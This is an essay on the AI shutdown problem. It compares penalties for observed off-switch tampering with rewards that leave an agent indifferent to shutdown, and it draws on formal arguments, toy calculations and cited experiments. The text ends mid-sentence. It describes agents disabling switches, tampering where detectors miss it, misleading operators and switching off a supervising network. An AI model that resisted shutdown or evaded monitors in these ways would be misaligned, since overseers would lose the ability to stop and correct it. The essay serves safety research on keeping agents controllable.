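# Penalising off-switch tampering versus removing the incentive to tamper: how each reward generalises

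## Why a trained agent might interfere with its off switch

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running code, browsing the web or moving a robot arm. People sometimes need to stop an agent because it has gone wrong or because they no longer want the task done. Most software doesn't interfere with being stopped, but a capable agent might, because stopping ends its progress on the task and it may be able to act in ways that make stopping less likely. The shutdown problem is the problem of building useful agents that people can still turn off.

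Developers can address the problem through the reward, the score that steers an agent's training. They can penalise tampering directly by subtracting reward when they observe the agent interfering with its off switch during training. Or they can use structural indifference, which covers any reward design under which the agent gains nothing by changing the chance or time of shutdown, whatever method it uses. Both approaches aim to produce an agent that leaves the switch alone, but the resulting agents may behave differently when, after deployment, they meet a way of avoiding shutdown that never came up in training.

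### The shutdown problem

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets three conditions for an agent: it shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, it does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and it otherwise pursues goals competently. The third condition rules out agents too weak to interfere with anything. The second includes causing the press because an agent that provokes people into switching it off is also of little use.

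Some agents cannot interfere with their off switch. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no information about its off switch and no way to reach it, so whether it stops depends only on the people running it. But an agent that can browse the web and talk to people could copy itself to another server, block access to its power source, or make promises and threats. In *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, Thornley treats these abilities as the means to resist shutdown and asks whether agents will also have a motive. Removing these abilities would probably make the agent much less useful, so the remaining option is to address the motive.

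"Motive" and "preference" are shorthand here, and the argument does not depend on a program having wants in the ordinary sense. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defines an agent as preferring one option to another if it would reliably choose the first over the second. The behaviour is not wholly hypothetical, since *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that each of seven recent models at least occasionally failed to stop on request.

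### How the reward creates the motive

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by letting it act in an environment, such as a simulated grid, a computer with files on it or a physical room, and scoring it with a reward. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training adjusts it so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes how an agent built on a language model observes the current state at each step and draws an action from its policy, after which the environment moves to a new state. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected total reward. These agents often receive their whole reward as a single score at the end of the episode.

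A reward can favour staying switched on even if it doesn't mention shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a small grid on which an agent collects coins. The run lasts two steps, but the agent gets three more if it moves onto a button. Standard reinforcement-learning agents often learn to press the button because the extra steps, though not rewarded themselves, give them time to collect both coins.

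Whether an agent gains by tampering with its off switch depends on its expected reward with and without tampering. Suppose an agent will earn 10 more units of reward if it keeps running and no more if it shuts down, and the chance of shutdown is 0.5. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.5 × 10 = 5. Tampering would cut the chance of shutdown to 0, but it would use time and computing power that could have earned the agent 1 unit on its task. Its expected reward would then be 10 − 1 = 9, so tampering gains the agent 4 units.

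Now add a penalty, which the training set-up applies only when it notices the tampering. In general, tampering pays when

**fall in shutdown probability × value of continuing > direct cost + detection probability × penalty**

The value of continuing is the agent's expected reward if it keeps running, minus its reward if it shuts down. The fall in shutdown probability depends on the route, which is the method the agent uses to make shutdown less likely or to delay it. In Thornley's formal set-up, the agent can leave the button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability *g*, or try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to *f*, a fall of *g* − *f*. The detection probability also depends on the route, because a set-up that always detects a cut cable may never detect a misleading email.

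An example from Thornley's longer proposal fits the same formula. An agent that leaves the button alone gets a reward of 1 at the first step and has a 0.1 chance of surviving to a second step worth 2. If it blocks the button, it gets nothing at the first step but survives with probability 0.9. Blocking lowers the probability of shutdown by 0.8, so the left side is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which exceeds the reward of 1 given up at the first step. Blocking therefore raises the expected total reward by 0.6, from 1.2 to 1.8.

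Interfering with an off switch always takes some effort, but that effort probably won't be enough to deter a trained agent. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. Anyone employing it would want it to be at least that patient. But the same agent will give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. Thornley's theorems extend this willingness to a wide class of agents whose preferences rank every pair of options.

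### How often is continuing worth so much?

Everything above assumes that the value of continuing is large and positive when someone wants the agent to stop. Thorstad thinks that much of the literature assumes this too quickly. An agent may have several goals, and one of them may be respect for what people want, which pulls against self-preservation. If an operator urgently asks for a shutdown, something may also be about to go badly wrong, and an agent that treats the request as evidence should lower its estimate of what continuing is worth. Thorstad compares this to a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when told to.

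He asks only whether these arguments show that it is hard to stop an agent whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, which is a narrower question than the general shutdown problem. He does not expect critics to dispute that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. Still, the point about information is a good one, and it applies directly to the inequality because a shutdown request can shrink the left side or turn it negative.

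For that to happen, though, the agent's choices must already be sensitive to what the operator wants. In the base case, the agent has no reason to consider this, because its reward depends only on task success. It gets a reward of 10 for continuing, whatever the operator's reasons for stopping it. Thorstad's dog has a history of training and affection. An agent might acquire the equivalent from the rest of its training, and perhaps many will. The two remedies are for developers who do not want to rely on that.

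### Two places to intervene

A direct penalty changes the right side of the inequality. Suppose we add a penalty of 10 to the base case, and the training set-up always detects one route, such as disabling the switch, but never detects another, such as talking the operator out of using it. Suppose also that the two routes are equally effective and equally easy. For the first route, the right side rises from 1 to 11, so tampering is no longer worthwhile. For the second, it stays at 1, and the agent still gains 4 by tampering.

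Structural indifference changes the left side. One design adds a correction term to the reward on shutdown to make shutdown worth as much as continuing. In the base case the term is 10, so the value of continuing becomes 10 − 10 = 0. Another design, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), shrinks the reward when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. It is meant to train agents that give up nothing to make a run longer or shorter. Either method brings the left side to zero for both routes, because neither depends on how the agent changed its chance of shutdown.

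| Reward | Gain from the route that the set-up always detects | Gain from the route that the set-up never detects |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 4 | 4 |
| Direct penalty of 10 | −6 | 4 |
| Structural indifference | −1 | −1 |

The reward in the bottom row needs no detector or list of forbidden acts, which is most of its appeal. But it discourages tampering only weakly, because the agent loses only the reward that tampering directly takes away. If some way of tampering lost the agent nothing, the two sides would tie at zero and the reward wouldn't affect the choice. When a penalty applies, it can be as large as the developers like.

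### What the reward favours and what the agent learns

The table describes which behaviour each reward makes optimal. A developer also needs to know what disposition an agent will have after training on that reward, and this does not follow from which behaviour is optimal. The reward is a number that the training process uses to adjust the policy. After training, only the policy remains, and its behaviour in unfamiliar situations depends on what it learned during training. Thornley's formal framework contains no reward function because it models an agent whose training is over.

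A trained agent can skilfully pursue a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe its past reward. It still moved skilfully around obstacles, but it had learned to follow the bot rather than to visit the spheres in the right order.

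Specification gaming means scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose. The fault lies in the reward, so better training makes the result worse. Goal misgeneralisation means learning, from a correct reward, a goal that fits the training cases but departs from the intended goal in new ones. Shah and colleagues use the term only for agents that keep their skills in the new setting, which excludes agents that simply become incompetent there.

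In the Monster Gridworld experiment, an agent trained with a correct reward learned the wrong goal. Agents gain 1 for each apple they collect and lose 1 whenever a monster catches them. They can also pick up shields, which carry no reward but destroy a monster on contact. The best policy is to collect shields while monsters are present and apples once they are gone. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were dead, and it ended with fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. The short episodes had given it little chance to learn the difference between "collect shields" and "collect shields when in danger". An agent trained on 100-step episodes experienced stretches without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent.

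A penalty for tampering can fail in two ways, as Thornley points out. The first is specification gaming: if some tampering is hard to detect, the agent can maximise its reward by learning to tamper unseen. The second can happen even if the developers catch every act of tampering in training. The agent may learn an aversion only to the methods it tried there, and have none to a method it discovers later. The two failures can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes of imperfect goals in general.

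The distinction also applies to structural indifference. If the correction term gives too little reward on shutdown, the agent still gains by tampering, which is a fault in the reward. Even a correction of exactly the right size could train an agent that seems indifferent in the training environment but is not indifferent elsewhere. The −1s in the table therefore describe optimal behaviour, and the case for structural indifference needs a further argument that agents will learn what the reward favours.

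Researchers disagree about how much training leaves open about the reward function an agent learns. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that it may leave a great deal open. In Thorstad's reconstruction, they assume that the agent has learned some reward function that gives the right behaviour in every state it visited, with no constraint on states it never visited. The agent then enters a new state where it can shut down or carry on. For any learned reward function that favours shutting down, swapping the value of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent could keep returning to produces another function that fits the training record equally well. If the agent discounts the future only slightly, the new function no longer favours shutdown. With more such states, the functions that favour shutdown become a small minority, so if all the candidates are equally likely, the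 agent will probably avoid shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the "equally likely" claim. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not be undecided about stealing an unattended albino snake, and modern AI systems also learn general features of situations that carry over to new cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects to a related argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, on the grounds that we can infer little about how a given agent will behave from what most value functions favour. This seems right as far as it goes, and equal likelihood is hard to defend as a description of trained networks. But sensible generalisation would help both remedies. If agents generalise this way, an aversion to tampering may well spread from penalised methods to new ones, and the penalty's blind spots would matter less than the table suggests. The comparison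 depends on which lesson an agent is more likely to carry over, that tampering is bad or that it should give up nothing to change when it is shut down.

Thornley describes three lines of defence. The first is full alignment, meaning agents that always do what people want, and the second is a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. The third, for agents in which the first two have failed, is neutrality about when shutdown happens. A direct penalty tries to build the second, which is difficult because "resisting shutdown" is a complicated idea. An agent is resisting if it delays shutdown by manipulating the user but not if it delays shutdown by doing the job well, and the difference depends on what people want. Neutrality is simpler because it concerns only when the run ends, and Thornley expects training to instil it more easily.

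## How a penalty for observed tampering works

Developers use a direct penalty to give an agent what Thornley calls reliable aversion, a trained reluctance to resist shutdown that outweighs whatever the agent would gain by resisting. An agent with this aversion leaves the switch alone even if staying on would help it do its task better. In Thornley's terms, it has a terminal reason not to tamper, in addition to a resource-preserving reason, which is the direct cost in the inequality above.

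### The training loop

Suppose developers are training an agent to clean up data on a server overnight, and an operator can stop it with a command. The developers first list the acts that count as tampering, such as deleting the script behind the stop command or starting a hidden second copy of the agent.

Next they build a detector, which can be a rule, a person or a classifier. A rule, such as an alarm that goes off whenever the script changes, is exact and takes little compute, but it covers only the acts its author thought of. A person who reads and labels some of the logs may recognise tampering that nobody listed, but reads slowly and can be fooled. A classifier is a second model trained on such labels. It scores every episode and makes most of its mistakes on logs unlike its training data.

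The developers then choose the size of the penalty, run the agent through many episodes, subtract the penalty whenever the detector fires, and update the policy. In a simple form of reinforcement learning that treats each action separately, the average update changes an action's score in proportion to

**probability of the action × (its expected reward − the policy's average reward)**

In the base case, leaving the switch alone earns 5 and disabling it earns 9. If the agent disables the switch in one episode out of ten, its average reward without a penalty is 5.4. The update on disabling is then 0.1 × (9 − 5.4) = +0.36, so the act becomes more common. Riedl (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, described this process in general terms: a learner discovers that the kill switch reduces its long-term reward, and so learns to disable the switch. If disabling the switch always incurs a penalty of 10,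 it earns −1 and the average reward drops to 4.4. The update becomes 0.1 × (−1 − 4.4) = −0.54, so the act becomes rarer.

The update also shrinks as the act gets rarer. When the agent disables the switch in only one episode out of a thousand, the same penalty produces an update of about −0.006. If the agent never tries an act, the update for that act is zero, however large the penalty. Developers can make tampering more frequent by staging tempting opportunities, but only those they have thought of.

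The formula leaves out how penalising one act can affect others. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so an update against disabling the switch may also make the agent less likely to hide a second copy of itself. An untried act is never penalised, so any protection against it has to come from this kind of generalisation.

### How large the penalty must be

The gain before penalty is what tampering would be worth to the agent if nothing detected it. By the inequality above, a penalty deters tampering only if it exceeds

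**gain before penalty ÷ detection probability**

In the base case, the gain from tampering is 4. If the set-up detects the route 90% of the time, the penalty must exceed 4 ÷ 0.9 = 4.44. The required penalty grows quickly as detection gets worse.

Detectors also flag some innocent acts, so a large penalty punishes those heavily too. The last column of the table gives the expected penalty for an innocent act, assuming the detector wrongly flags it 5% of the time and the full penalty is just large enough to deter the tampering.

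| Detection probability | Penalty must exceed | Expected charge on the innocent act |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 4.44 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 8 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 40 | 2 |
| 1% | 400 | 20 |
| 0% | No finite penalty is enough | – |

In the bottom row the expected penalty is zero times its size, which is zero for every finite size.

Suppose the innocent act is a server restart that is worth 1 unit to the task. With 50% detection, the agent still restarts the server when it should. With 10% detection, a penalty large enough to deter tampering reduces the expected reward for a restart by 2 units, so the agent stops restarting the server too. With these numbers, a penalty can deter tampering without also deterring the restart only if the detection probability is above 20%. More generally, the ratio of the detection probability to the false-alarm probability has to exceed the ratio of the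 gain from tampering to the value of the innocent act.

The threshold also rises with the value of continuing. If continuing is worth 1,000 units rather than 10, the gain from tampering before the penalty is 499, and at 90% detection the penalty must exceed 554. An aversion strong enough for the training tasks may therefore be too weak for a more valuable task.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) isolates this problem by penalising harm every time, so that detection plays no part. In a small simulated world, a network can either bring water to a thirsty person, for a fixed reward of 3, or continue its own task and receive a penalty for neglecting the person. The network prefers neglect once the reward for its own task exceeds 3 plus the penalty. Penalties of 1, 10 and 1,000 therefore fail when the task reward exceeds 4, 13 and 1,003 respectively, and no fixed penalty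 works for every possible task reward.

A fixed penalty can deter tampering if the rewards are bounded. Balogh shows that if the value of every option lies between −M and M, a penalty above 2M is always enough, because no two options can differ in value by more than 2M. When detection is imperfect, the same reasoning raises this threshold to 2M divided by the probability of detection. A developer who wants a guarantee therefore needs to limit the task's reward and ensure a minimum probability of detection, and limiting the reward is much easier.

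### Which acts count as tampering

So far we have assumed that everyone agrees on what the detector should flag. Suppose an operator plans to stop a research agent at five o'clock unless its results look promising. One agent does a good analysis and another invents its results, and the operator lets both keep running. Both agents have reduced their chance of shutdown by the same amount.

On Thornley's account, only the second agent is resisting, because it manipulated the user. A detector that measures only the change in the chance of shutdown cannot tell the two agents apart, so it also has to check whether the operator got what they wanted.

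Simpler definitions exist, but they are too permissive. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) defines an agent as not resisting shutdown if it eventually shuts down, even if it first holds out for a while or improperly influences the decision. The definition also accepts an agent that shuts down as soon as it can because its reward is negative everywhere except at shutdown.

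Carey and Everitt (2023) proposed a stricter standard called shutdown instructability. Nayebi restates its three conditions in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). The agent must stop when the human says stop, the human must say stop whenever stopping has the higher expected value for them given what they know, and shutting down at the outset must do no harm on average. Because the second condition is about what the human would gain from stopping rather than carrying on, even this formal definition depends on human preferences.

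Thornley and Thorstad also disagree about what the definition should cover. Thornley requires that an agent not cause its own shutdown. Thorstad drops this requirement because an agent whose actions are about to lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. A detector built to Thornley's definition, unlike one built to Thorstad's, might penalise an agent for warning people about itself.

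Errors on the two sides do different damage. If the definition is too narrow, training actively strengthens whatever tampering it leaves out, because an unflagged act that gains 4 units gets a positive update. (This is how a penalised agent can end up using a method that the penalty misses.)

If the definition of tampering is too broad, the agent learns to avoid harmless or useful contact with the switch. Nate Soares and colleagues, whose 2015 criteria Thorstad sets out, wanted agents to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break. But an agent that loses reward for any change to the stop script will not fix a bug in it, and may not even test it. Most operators would also want to hear a warning such as "If you stop me now, the database will be half copied", even though it delays shutdown. If a labeller flags it as manipulation, the agent learns not to give such warnings.

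Thornley concludes that a trained aversion to tampering cannot give real assurance by itself. The aversion would have to cover every likely form of tampering and always outweigh the agent's reasons to tamper, and people cannot yet predict or explain the behaviour of AI systems well enough to be confident of either. Thornley adds that developers have no way to check which lesson an agent has learned, and that an agent may start working against its training partway through. These are reasons to doubt that developers could know a penalty had worked, but they do not show that penalties fail. He still thinks reliable aversion is a good target.

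### Graded penalties, adjustable weights and forfeits

A flat penalty is the same for delaying shutdown by a minute as for disabling the switch permanently, so an agent that is going to incur it anyway might as well disable the switch. A graded penalty avoids this by growing in proportion to the fall in shutdown probability. In the base case, where continuing is worth 10, a rate above 10 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 11.1 per unit of probability deters tampering of any degree, provided the set-up detects it 90% of the time. But the detector has to estimate how much each act changed the chance of shutdown, as well as whether the act was tampering.

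Developers can also let training set the size of the penalty. They choose a limit, such as one detected act of tampering per thousand episodes, and penalise each detection by a weight that rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. For the route with 90% detection, the weight has to reach about 4.44 before tampering stops increasing the agent's expected reward. Developers then don't have to guess the right penalty, and the weight adapts when the stakes change during training. But a route that never sets off the detector never raises the weight.

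A third variant ends the episode as soon as the detector fires, so the agent loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. In the base case, tampering removes a 0.5 chance of shutdown, which gains the agent half the remaining reward, before any deductions. If the detector catches at least half of all attempts, the expected loss is at least as large as that gain, however much the task is worth.

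Balogh trained networks with a similar rule. A supervising network ended the learner's run whenever the learner proposed something harmful, so the learner never gained by causing harm, whatever its own reward. Balogh then gave the learner a way to switch the supervisor off, which became worthwhile once the reward for helping fell below about 0.82 of the learner's own reward per step. With the learner's own reward at 6 and the reward for helping at 3, the learner frequently switched the supervisor off in all five runs of each version that used this rule. It had avoided the listed harms, but the list did not include disabling the supervisor. In a real system the detector is also part of the environment, and the more reward it can take away, the more an agent gains by disabling it.

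### Giving the switch strict priority

If no task reward can outweigh the penalty, the agent in effect gives the switch strict priority over the task. Nayebi builds a design on this idea.

His starting point is *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a model in which a human can press a robot's off switch and the robot can disable it. A robot that takes its reward for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. The 2016 remedy was to make the robot uncertain about what people value, so that it treats a press as information. Nayebi instead writes the desired behaviour into the reward. In each round, the agent can propose an action and wait for approval, disable the switch and act, or shut itself down. Five terms then determine its score:

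- Deference gives +1 for waiting and −1 for either alternative.
- Switch access subtracts the change in the agent's own estimate that the switch works, which makes it a graded penalty.
- Truthfulness gives +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
- Low impact subtracts up to 1 for changing what the agent could still achieve on a set of side measures.
- The task reward comes last and stays within fixed limits.

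The agent maximises a weighted sum of these terms, and the gaps between the weights determine which terms take priority. For example, let the task reward lie between −1 and 1, let the low-impact term be either 0 or −1, and let the weights be 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 in the order above. These values satisfy Nayebi's conditions. If the agent disables the switch instead of waiting, it loses 2 × 7 = 14 on deference. It can gain at most 8 on truthfulness, 3 on low impact and 2 on the task, a total of 13, and the switch-access term can only add to the loss. Waiting therefore always scores at least 1 point more than disabling the switch.

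The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that someone has already identified the tampering. The model labels "disable the switch and act" as a separate move, and the deference term depends on that label. The proof that the agent preserves the switch then takes one line, but it assumes that waiting never disables the switch. Outside the model, an agent could propose a routine software update, wait for approval, and then install it, breaking the stop command.

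The switch-access term should catch that case, but Nayebi counts a switch as working if a stop order leads to one of the shutdown states, and defines those states to include wherever a stop order leads. Taken literally, this definition counts every switch as working, so a developer would need an independent test of whether the agent is really off. Even with such a test, the term penalises change in either direction, so repairing a broken switch would be penalised as much as breaking a working one.

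Manipulation is even harder to penalise. Suppose the agent proposes to send the operator a progress report that contains only true sentences but leaves out a serious failure. The agent scores full marks for deference and truthfulness, and the switch still works. Nayebi acknowledges that a truthful message can omit crucial information, and relies on the low-impact term to deal with such omissions. Whether that term penalises this one depends on which side measures the developers chose.

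The proofs allow the agent to learn the five terms imperfectly, but the theorems require the error in the total score to stay small on every possible history. This is stricter than the mean-squared error mentioned in the abstract, which is an average. If the learned deference term scored one unfamiliar act of tampering as waiting, the weights above would produce an error of 14. The bound on the chance of failure would then exceed 1 and guarantee nothing. With these weights, the gaps suffice over many rounds only if the agent values a reward one step ahead at less than 1/41 of an immediate one. For more patient agents, Nayebi proposes widening the gaps or clipping the rewards.

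Strict priority therefore makes the penalty strong enough, since no reward within the limits can outweigh it. But the penalty still depends on recognising tampering. Nayebi more or less says so when he describes the remaining problem as one of data coverage and evaluation quality.

### The case for penalties

Penalties are easy to adopt. Developers add one term to a reward they already compute, keep their training algorithm, and can swap in a better detector when they have one. They can also use the detector's log to see what the agent has been trying to do.

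A penalty also leaves the agent free to value longer runs. If a thorough data-cleaning job takes five hours and a quick one takes two, a penalised agent can choose the thorough one, as long as it doesn't interfere with the operator's ability to stop it. Thorstad objects that agents trained to be neutral about run length lose this freedom. They still choose the short run some of the time, however much more they could achieve in the long one.

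Penalties may teach an agent a general concept, that of not defying requests to stop. Thorstad points out that Thornley's first theorem assumes an agent that cares only about where tampering leads, not about tampering itself. An agent that respects human preferences is unlikely to be like that once someone has asked it to stop, because defying the request differs from complying with it even if everything afterwards is the same. Penalties that follow explicit requests train the agent on this difference. An agent built on a language model already has some representation of requests and of defying them, so "don't defy a request to stop" may be easier to learn than a long list of forbidden acts. Thorstad also thinks that developers need to train this aversion only if the agent would otherwise be disposed to resist, and that critics would have to show that it would be.

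The agent could plausibly learn "don't tamper", but "don't set off the detector" fits most of the same training data. The two lessons lead to different behaviour only when the detector is wrong, and the reward then favours the second. Developers can make the first more likely by penalising many dissimilar kinds of tampering, and by having people check for undetected tampering before it has earned the agent much reward.

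## Why a penalised agent may turn to a method the penalty misses

An agent that has learned "don't set off the detector" still gains by staying on, so it has reason to use any method of staying on that it expects the detector to miss. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the general pattern in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia Arbital. A nearest unblocked strategy is the option most like the forbidden one among those the prohibition does not cover.

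The entry describes an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 units from the value of any event in which it does so. This stops the heroin plan, but the AI switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it plans research into a new one that isn't on the list. After they penalise all forcible drugging by the AI, it plans to build a separate machine to drug people, and later to pay people to do it.

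### The argument

Behind the story is an argument with three premises:

1. The agent searches for whatever best serves its underlying preference, and the penalty leaves that preference unchanged.
2. The space of options is so rich that nobody can list every option that would work about as well as the forbidden one.
3. The penalty covers less than the concept its designers had in mind.

The conclusion is that the best remaining option will probably resemble the forbidden one and fall just outside the penalty.

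In the shutdown case, the underlying preference comes from the task reward, which developers can't simply remove. *RLVP* (2026), which gives design rules for penalties that a program can check, trained agents on a penalty with no reward for the outcome. The agents' task success fell to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing useful. *RLVP* therefore recommends letting the outcome reward drive the training and using the penalty only to steer it. This is sensible, but a penalised agent still earns its 10 units by carrying on.

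Yudkowsky explains the second premise through a contrast with noughts and crosses, where a designer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none does the same job. Nobody can check everything an agent might type into a computer or write to an operator. Chess also has too many possibilities to list, but a chess program has an exact test for a win, so its designers don't have to keep patching its play. Developers have no exact test for resisting shutdown, because whether an act counts as resistance depends partly on what people want.

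The third premise follows from how people build good penalties. *RLVP* recommends penalising a specific action that a machine can check, such as running a destructive command. A vaguer penalty would be harder to apply correctly, but resisting shutdown covers more than any list of such actions. Yudkowsky compares the concept to "poisonous", a single word for a set of molecules with a very irregular boundary.

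Similar options tend to be good for an agent for the same reason. If disabling the switch was attractive because it kept the agent running, anything else that keeps it running is attractive too. The best remaining option could look quite different from the forbidden one, but for safety it matters only that the option works and escapes the penalty.

The problem recurs because an agent's options grow with its abilities. Developers see an unwanted plan and add a penalty, and the agent switches to an acceptable plan. When the agent becomes more capable, it may be able to carry out a better plan that the penalty doesn't cover. Tests can therefore show only that the penalty works for the options the agent had at the time. Yudkowsky would rather limit agents to approved kinds of action than forbid bad ones and leave the rest open. That would rule out many unforeseen methods, but it would also make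 agents much less useful for open-ended work.

People do train agents with a task reward and a tampering penalty, a design that maximises one thing and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties. One commenter on the entry thought the warning was aimed at designs of this kind, which nobody sensible would pursue because they looked hopeless for many other reasons. The commenter also raised a stronger objection, that sophisticated AI systems may not pursue explicitly represented goals at all. A reward of the form "do X but not Y" may produce a network that does not search for the best way to do X, in which case the first premise would fail.

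### A penalty of 10 and two routes

In the base case, removing the chance of shutdown is worth 5 to the agent before any deductions. Suppose developers add a penalty of 10 for detected tampering. In training, the agent practised one method of tampering, which uses up 1 unit of reward before any penalty. The set-up detects this method 90% of the time, so the expected penalty is 9. Overall, using the method changes the agent's expected reward by 5 − 1 − 9 = −5.

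The agent then finds a new route that works equally well. Using it reduces the agent's gain by 2 units, but the set-up detects it only 10% of the time, so the expected penalty is 1 and the agent still gains 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. By the threshold given earlier, the penalty would have to exceed 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 to deter the agent from using this route.

The table adds a third route, which costs 3 units and which the set-up detects 1% of the time.

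| Route | Cost | Detection probability | Gain with no penalty | Gain with penalty of 10 | Gain with penalty of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | 1 | 90% | 4 | −5 | −23.9 |
| New | 2 | 10% | 3 | 2 | −0.1 |
| Discovered later | 3 | 1% | 2 | 1.9 | 1.69 |

A penalty of 31 deters the new route but barely affects the third route, which only a penalty above 200 would deter. With a penalty of 31 and the earlier false-alarm rate of 5%, an innocent act would also incur an average penalty of about 1.55 units, more than the server restart was worth.

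With no penalty, the agent would choose the practised route because it takes the least effort. Once the penalty exceeds 1.25, the agent would prefer the new route, even though the practised route remains better than not tampering until the penalty reaches 4.44. Developers who monitor only the practised route would see tampering disappear and might conclude that the penalty had worked.

These figures show what each route would earn under the training set-up, but a trained agent may not behave accordingly. An agent that estimates its chance of being penalised may act much in line with the table. One that has learned only to avoid the practised route has no aversion to the new one and would treat it as a gain of 3.

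### Eurisko and the changing rules

Eurisko, a program written by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat, repeatedly got round new prohibitions in the early 1980s. Lenat entered it in a tournament for Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets on a budget of one trillion credits. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets, altered the designs and kept what worked. Most players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won easily. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that most of its opponents surrendered within minutes.

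The organisers then changed the rules to exclude some of its designs. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes one such change. Each fleet had to keep part of its tonnage away from the battle in ships that carried fuel. Lenat's fleet used warships for this, and they could trade places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers slowed this exchange for 1982. According to Lenat, the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged, so that it wouldn't make the rest of the fleet less agile.

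Eurisko won again in 1982. Many of its best designs were now illegal or useless, but Lenat explains in *EURISKO* that most of the general rules it had worked out were still valid, including a preference for nearly extreme designs. The new fleet consisted mainly of fast ships with no armour, almost the reverse of the previous year's, so "nearest" shouldn't be taken too literally. The organisers had banned particular designs, but the program kept the knowledge it had used to find them. Johnson says the organisers threatened to end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won a third time.

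Lenat checked Eurisko's results about every 12 hours, removed bad rules and rewarded good ones, and credited himself with 60% of the first win. He also wanted it to find loopholes, because he aimed to win the tournament. More importantly, Eurisko had no trained aversion to the forbidden designs. Lenat gave it the new rules and it searched again. Its history therefore supports the argument's claim about search in a rich space of options, but it isn't evidence about what a neural network learns from being penalised.

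### Learning the general restriction

A network trained with several penalties might also learn to avoid related behaviour that none of them covers. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its programmers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, and it breaks a red one. Armstrong suggests giving the robot all of these prohibitions, or patches, and having it infer what they are meant to prevent. Even the first patch needs some inference of this kind, because the robot has to recognise white vases in different places and under different lighting.

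Armstrong hopes the idea would extend to less obvious cases. From patches such as "don't vacuum the cat" and "don't use bleach on paintings", a robot might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. The equivalent hope for shutdown is that an agent penalised for several kinds of tampering would also avoid a kind it had never tried. A later comment, apparently by Armstrong, says that he no longer really agrees with the post, but gives no reasons.

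This works only if the examples are varied enough to rule out narrow readings. Penalties for ten versions of the practised route would teach the agent little about the new one. Yudkowsky doubts that any set of examples labelled by people would cover every way bad options can differ. This may be too pessimistic for agents built on language models, which start with concepts learned from human writing. As another commenter on Armstrong's post points out, a child told off for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking other vases is allowed.

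The intended restriction must also be easier to learn than the alternatives. One commenter argues that neural networks tend to fit simple, smooth functions first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replies that this helps only when the unwanted lesson is more complicated than the intended one. If people press a button to give reward, "reward comes from the button" may be the simplest account of the data. Armstrong similarly worries that the robot will learn to manipulate the people who write the patches. In the shutdown case, "don't tamper" may not be simpler than "don't set off the alarm", especially if the alarm is a single file that the agent can read.

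Reward training adds a difficulty that Armstrong's robot doesn't face. If nobody has written a patch about blue vases, the robot has no information about them either way. But training rewards an agent for any route the detector misses, which is evidence against the general restriction. The agent is therefore most likely to infer that restriction, as Armstrong wants, when the detector catches nearly every route the agent tries in training, even if those are only a small share of the possible routes.

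### How many goals fit the training

The theorem outlined earlier, from *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023), gives a precise account of how much the training examples leave open, under strong assumptions. The paper considers an agent that moves among a finite number of states and has learned some reward for each. It defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's actions were the best available in every state it visited during training.

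The game CoinRun, in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin, illustrates the set. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both belong to the set. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The theorem concerns an agent in an unfamiliar state that can either shut down or carry on. Shutdown leads to a final state, which the agent visits once. Carrying on can lead to a recurring state, one to which the agent can keep returning. Let V be the number of visits it can expect to make, with later visits counting for less. Shutting down can be the best choice only if

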